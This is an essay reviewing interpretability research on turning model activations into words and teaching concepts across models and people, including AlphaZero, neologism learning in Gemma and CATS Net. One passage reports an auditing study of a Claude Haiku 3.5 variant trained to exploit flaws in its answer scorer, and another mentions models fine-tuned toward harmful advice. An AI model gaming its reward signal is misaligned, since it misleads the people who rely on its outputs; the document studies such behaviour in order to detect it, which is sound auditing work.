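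In both methods, the model that reads the activations may already contain the answer. According to Denamganaï, Li and colleagues found that common tests of these readers can be solved from the text alone, and that the readers' outputs often reflect their own stored information instead of the target's. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the target is especially prone to this, since the two contain nearly the same information.

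### Concepts that take several tokens

Many concepts need more than one token. Simple tools called lenses turn an activation into a ranking of single tokens, so they might show "black" when the model has in fact represented a black hole. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, extended these tools with a method called Concept Lens:

1. An existing lens suggests likely first tokens, such as "black".
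2. The model completes each of them in several ways, using the original text as a guide, which gives candidates such as "black hole".
3. The model reads each candidate in a fixed prompt that continues with an unrelated fact about Paris. The activations during that fact, minus their usual values, represent the candidate.
4. The method ranks the candidates and ordinary tokens together, by how closely each one matches the original activation.

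The researchers tested this on 2,400 sentences that required an unstated intermediate concept. For example, a model has to infer "black hole" from a description of an object that traps light before it can answer "event horizon". Across five models, the right concept reached the top ten at some layer in 36.6% of cases with one underlying lens and 54.5% with another. An older method with a fixed list of concepts reached 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80.2 to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model and lens. The method was therefore much better at ranking the right concept than at generating it as a candidate, which is a serious limitation for unfamiliar concepts.

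Gong and colleagues also swapped concepts, for example by removing the representation of "black hole" and adding that of another concept. The answer for the new concept then entered the model's top ten in 27.6 to 60.9% of trials, compared with 1.7 to 4.8% for random directions. This is good evidence that the models use these representations. The readout scores are harder to interpret, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may sometimes reach the answer without representing the expected concept.

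### Combining activations

If descriptions reflect concepts, combining activations should combine their descriptions predictably. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* with word analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". They added and subtracted the activations of the three given words and checked whether the verbaliser's description included the fourth. Across four models and about 30,000 combinations, the target word appeared in 80 to 87% of descriptions when the activations came from the words' own positions. The subtracted word almost never appeared, although it was closely related to one of the added words.

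The verbaliser might produce "queen" from "woman" alone, so the researchers looked at the analogies where descriptions of the third word by itself never mentioned the target. In these cases, the combined vector still produced the target in 77 to 82% of descriptions. The verbalisers were trained only on single activations, so they had generalised to combined ones. The effect was less robust at later positions in the prompt, where only the largest model kept most of it.

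The analogies use familiar relations, such as countries and their capitals or verbs and their past tenses, and every answer is an existing word. They therefore don't test combinations of concepts that restrict each other, such as "red" and "triangle", or combinations that have no name.

The researchers also described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original. For three models that had learned to give harmful advice, an AI agent used the descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had taught, and another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. Guesses based on the autoencoder's descriptions averaged 2.67, and those based on an activation oracle's averaged 3.18. An agent that could only talk to the models averaged 1.80. The autoencoder's descriptions tended to open with the format of a text, such as a blog post, and only briefly mention the subject that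 hinted at the fine-tuning, so the agent often overlooked it.

### Who has read the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a reader benefits, an audit with an AI agent as the reader. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate into recipes. The agent had to find the common cause of dozens of odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one. The autoencoder's descriptions gave the agent an idea that connected the habits, which is close to communicating a concept.

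However, the verbaliser had started as a copy of the modified model, so its weights contained the same information about the scoring flaws. It may have recalled some of this information instead of reading it from the activations. Swapping in descriptions of unrelated activations, as in the tests of latent messages, would help to distinguish recall from reading. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* makes this kind of comparison, using an independent model's predictions from matching and mismatched descriptions.

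The reconstructor has a similar advantage as a reader because it too starts as a copy of the target. When it reads "red", it can use the target's own way of grouping colours. A high reconstruction score therefore shows that words are enough to communicate between two systems that already share nearly all their concepts, but not that another reader would attach the same concepts to those words. Denamganaï cites a test by Anurin that comes closer to showing this, in which one model's reconstructor read descriptions written by another model's verbaliser. The descriptions remained usable, though the switch lost about 20 to 60% of what reinforcement learning had gained. But Anurin also found that the descriptions were largely summaries of the input, which any competent reader can use.

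People have played a small part in these measurements. Two of the original study's researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, but only to check an automatic grader that looked for signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Denamganaï used the reconstructor in place of a person, and Bazzani and Mossing used language models to read and judge the descriptions. To test whether a description conveys a concept to a person, we could give people descriptions of a model's activations and ask them to sort new cases as the model does. A second group would get descriptions of unrelated activations, and a third would get the original text, since a good summary of the text might help people just as much as a description of the activations.

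## Teaching a concept that the receiver lacks

Unfamiliar concepts are a harder test of communication than familiar ones. A message about a familiar concept only has to identify it, as "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas. If the receiver lacks the concept, the message has to convey which things belong to it, and the receiver has to apply it to cases the message didn't mention.

### Measuring before and after

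A score after the message isn't enough, because the receiver may have known the concept all along or improved through practice. A sound experiment has four steps:

1. Test the receiver on cases that require the concept.
2. Convey the concept.
3. Test the receiver on new cases. Chance should decide which cases go into the first test and which into the last, so that neither is easier by design.
4. Take a control group through the same steps, with equal practice but a message about something else.

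The effect of the message is then

(after − before) for the taught group − (after − before) for the control group

Suppose some people can't tell which peppers a shop sorts as red and which as orange. One group studies 20 peppers sorted by colour, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 85%. Another group studies 20 peppers sorted by size, and its accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, perhaps because they now look at peppers more closely. Subtracting the second group's 10-point gain from the first group's 35-point gain leaves 25 points for the message about colour.

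A receiver with a low first score may already have the concept but fail to recognise that it applies. A message that teaches the receiver when to apply the concept still teaches it something, but has to convey much less than a message that teaches the concept itself.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Earlier researchers had used probes to show that AlphaZero encodes chess concepts people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack.

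AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible moves and replies. At each position, the researchers compared the line of play it preferred with lines it had judged worse. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v·hₜ⁺ ≥ v·hₜ⁻

at every step t, where hₜ⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and hₜ⁻ the activation in a worse one. Such a vector stands for something that AlphaZero's plan increases and the alternatives don't. With the inequality reversed, it stands for something the plan avoids. Nobody has to name the concept or label any examples.

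The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas that only the stronger version had learned were more likely to be advanced. They searched two layers where activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than activations from grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 versus 6,544 in the other).

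Most of the resulting vectors were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate vector, the researchers found positions that fitted it and trained a student on AlphaZero's choices in some of them. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. After training, the student had to choose moves in positions it hadn't seen. For comparison, another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

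The second filter was novelty. If uᵢ are the main directions in the activations from human games and wᵢ those from AlphaZero's games, the score is

min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢwᵢ‖²

where the weights βᵢ and γᵢ make each error as small as possible. A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games rebuild the concept better than directions from human games do. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1% of what was left, so fewer than two candidates in 100 survived both filters.

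The machine students learned much more from the selected positions than from random ones. But students trained on the selected positions also improved more when tested on random positions, so the selected positions seem to have taught chess better in general. Some of the students' progress on a concept may therefore have come from playing better overall. The novelty score is also limited because it measures what appears in human games, and a player could understand an idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

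### Teaching four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

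| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with eight rises, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. A gain that large is still unlikely to be chance, but the evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

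In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position enough that White could sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice loses. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

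The researchers acknowledge that provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess. They suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it connects with which positions. If so, the grandmasters may have learned to use familiar ideas in new positions. I would still count that as learning a new concept, because a concept is a way of grouping cases and the grandmasters had not grouped these positions together before.

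The larger gap is the lack of a control group of players. The grandmasters had just seen a dozen or more examples of AlphaZero choosing moves that people find unnatural, so they may just have looked for stranger moves on the final test. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that top players are harder to influence this way because they already search for unobvious moves. That is plausible, but these players scored 25% on the first test, so they weren't finding AlphaZero's unobvious moves on their own. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, as one of the machine students did.

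A comparison with a control group would need far more players. Suppose half of the 22-point gain came from practice and from getting used to AlphaZero's style, so that a control group would finish at 36%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between that and the taught players' 47% would require about 310 answers per group. That means 26 players per group solving 12 puzzles each, or more if the players differ in ability. There are too few world champions to fill both groups, so the study would have to use weaker players. Schut and colleagues chose the very best players because they expected that only experts at the frontier could learn such concepts, and they note that other players might need a different kind of teaching.

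### A new word for a model that doesn't change

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, studied teaching in the other direction, from people to a language model. They added an invented word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, an open Google model with 4 billion parameters, and trained only that word's vector.

1. They gave the new word the vector of an unrelated existing word, such as "single".
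2. They added a request to ordinary questions, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the new word.
3. They paired each question with one answer that showed the concept and one that didn't. A stronger language model wrote the answers that showed it.
4. They adjusted the word's vector to make the first answer more likely, both in itself and compared with the second.

They used 700 questions for training and 100 new ones for testing. Their score is the share of the gap that the word closes between the model's normal behaviour and the training answers:

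(score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training answers − normal score)

The researchers also asked the model what the word meant. To check its reply, they substituted the reply for the word and measured the behaviour again, a method they call plug-in evaluation. To get a longer description, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and had a Gemini model condense the answers into one instruction.

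| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did well, considering that the training contained no definitions of the word. But a description can score high without being accurate. The one for wrong answers scored 127% because it contained instructions to produce things like random characters and cut-off sentences, which are wrong but aren't plausible mistakes.

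Gemma may also have shown the concept in its answers without describing it. It answered the twelve questions while the new word was affecting its style, so what Gemini wrote could reflect how short or flattering the answers were rather than what they said. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word "like", and it could have happened with several of the other concepts.

Some synonyms, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms, worked for models but would make no sense to a person. When the new word meant a one-sentence answer, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and those of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash from a median of 37 to 4. Relying on one model to check another's descriptions can therefore be misleading, because both models may interpret a word in a way that no human reader would.

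### Whether Gemma lacked any of these concepts

Gemma surely had concepts of flattery and of short answers before the experiment, so the new words could succeed by referring to those existing concepts. The researchers also tried five more complex concepts, such as vocabulary related to islands. For four of the five, answers produced with the new word did about as well as answers written from an ordinary English description, which suggests that existing words could express those concepts too.

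The concept "likely" had a better chance of being new to Gemma. The researchers trained a new word for it, counting an answer as likely if a stronger Gemini model gave it a clearly higher probability than it gave Gemma's usual answer. They trained this word together with words for "short" and "numerical", and compared the result with putting five examples in the prompt. When asked only for likely answers, Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with the examples.

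However, short answers also tended to be likely. The table shows the share of Gemma's answers with each property when the request used the new words.

| Request | Short | Numerical | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 33% | 72% |
| Likely | 63% | 29% | 67% |
| Numerical | 5% | 97% | 10% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 77% | 24% |

Asking for a short answer produced likely answers at least as often as asking for a likely answer did, so a word that meant little more than "short" would have passed the first test. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model didn't shorten its answers when they asked for numerical, likely ones. The last two rows partly support them, because adding "likely" raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making more of them short. But the answers also became less numerical, which could explain some of the rise. Gemma may have learned part of a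 new concept, and 24% is a fairer measure of how much it learned than 67%.

The new words combined with each other, as concepts should. For all three properties at once, the words scored 0.48 and the examples scored 0.39 on an average that gives most weight to the weakest property. For "short" alone, the examples did better.

### Whether old words are enough

These experiments grew out of an earlier position paper, in which Hewitt and colleagues argue that people and machines group things differently and that existing words can't express the difference well. Hewitt likewise concludes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that human languages as they exist now are "not up to the challenge". If researchers call some activity in a network "sentiment", they tend to assume that it matches the human concept. Using a new word helps them remember that it may not. A single word is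 also easier to combine with other words than a description is. If English speakers had to describe a house each time they mentioned one, they would have had trouble coming up with "houseboat" or "courthouse".

People often learn new concepts from descriptions made of words they already know. A medical student can learn what a fistula is from a sentence about an abnormal passage between two organs. The position paper concedes most of this objection and grants that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though perhaps only at inconvenient length. The remaining disagreement is about convenience, and a definition solves that by attaching a short new word to the long description.

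The neologism experiments fit this reply fairly well. Existing single words closed 39% of the gap on average, but long descriptions closed 83%, close to the 92% for the trained word. However, Gemma almost certainly had these concepts, and it both wrote and read the descriptions. Hewitt also notes that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned, and that they may describe a concept less well if it doesn't show up in the choice of words.

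Chess provides the best support for the argument for new language. Schut and colleagues could describe one of their concepts only as, roughly, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". No player could solve the puzzles from that description, so the researchers taught with examples instead of words. But they didn't test a longer description, so language may not have been the obstacle. A useful follow-up would teach one group of players with examples and another with several pages of explanation.

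### CATS Net: a concept in twenty numbers

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, tested whether one network could send another a concept that the second had never learned. Their CATS Net looks at a picture and answers yes or no to whether it belongs to a category. The category comes in as a concept vector of 20 numbers. One part of the network turns this vector into a set of gates g, each between 0 and 1, and the other part multiplies them with its own activations x:

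zᵢ = xᵢgᵢ

The gates let some properties of the picture through and suppress others, so the vector for "apple" turns the same network into an apple detector. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the concept vectors.

The researchers trained 100 pairs of networks on a set of small photographs in 100 categories. In each pair, the teacher learned every category and the student learned all but one, with a different category missing each time.

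1. For each of the 99 shared categories, the researchers generated 97 versions of the teacher's vector.
2. They trained a translation network to turn each version into the student's own vector for that category.
3. They passed the teacher's vector for the missing category, such as "apple", through the translation network.
4. They gave the result to the student and tested it on pictures. The student's weights didn't change.

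The students were right 72.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a strict test because the student had no training on the category, the translation network had no pair for it, and the researchers repeated the test for all 100 categories.

Guo and colleagues did not compare the translated vector with the vectors the student already had. Suppose the student used its own vector for "pear" to look for apples. If it accepted half of the apples and 4% of the other pictures, it would be right 73% of the time on an even mix of the two. The translation network learned only to produce vectors for familiar categories, so its output for "apple" may well lie close to "pear". They could check this by testing whether the translated vector does better than each student's best existing one.

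The students also didn't have to learn their own picture features, because all the networks received them from ResNet50, an older network already trained to recognise objects in a large collection of photographs. Those features may separate apples from pears before the student learns anything. If so, the message only has to indicate which features to use, which is easier than conveying what an apple looks like.

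In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained networks with compressed word vectors as the concepts for 99 categories, then gave them the word vector for the hundredth. Accuracy averaged 74.7%, compared with 69.7% for vectors based on people's similarity judgements. For everyday objects, a network can apparently learn as much from a word's relations to other words as from another network's concept vector. They say their method is mainly limited to concrete, visible things, and that abstract concepts such as justice would be harder.

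### Comparing the three experiments

| | AlphaZero | New words | CATS Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A chess program stronger than any person | Example answers, written by a stronger language model | A small image network |
| Receiver | Four grandmasters | A language model with fixed weights | 100 small image networks with fixed weights |
| Message | Puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations | One trained word vector | 20 numbers, after translation |
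| Did the receiver lack the concept? | Probably, at least in these positions | Mostly not | It had no training on the category, but probably had useful features |
| New cases | 25% correct before, 47% after | 92% of the gap closed on average | 72.9% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Comparison with equal practice | For the machine students only | Examples in the prompt, for some concepts | None |

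CATS Net is the only one of the three in which the receiver used a vector from the sender's own concept space. The researchers used AlphaZero's activations to choose puzzles for the grandmasters, who learned from the puzzles without seeing the activations. This approach is probably more promising for people, who can't read vectors but are good at learning from well-chosen examples.

### People learning from language models

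No known experiment has taught people a new concept using a language model's activations. The closest recent human study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), used vision models. Participants received three hints about a visual element that a model responds to, including one computer-generated picture, but no verbal description. They then had to mark where the element was most pronounced in an image. This tests whether people can understand a wordless message, but they can succeed by recognising a colour or texture they already know.

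Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, suggests using a model's representations to teach people new concepts, either before explaining the model to them or through a Socratic exchange. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to teach people in conversation and adapt to what each person understands. They warn that this would be hard to evaluate, because the person's replies become part of the method. A control group would also be harder to design, since no two people would get the same lesson. They consider the approach less suitable for high-stakes settings where a model might be deceptive, because it depends on the model cooperating.

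An experiment with a language model would also need a way to tell whether the concept was worth learning. In chess, AlphaZero's moves are usually better than a person's, so agreeing with it is a sign of progress even if nobody can name the idea. If a language model groups some court judgments together and people learn to reproduce the grouping, they have learned the model's concept, but the concept could still be an accident of the training data. To check, researchers could test whether people who had learned the concept predicted the outcomes of new cases better than people who hadn't.
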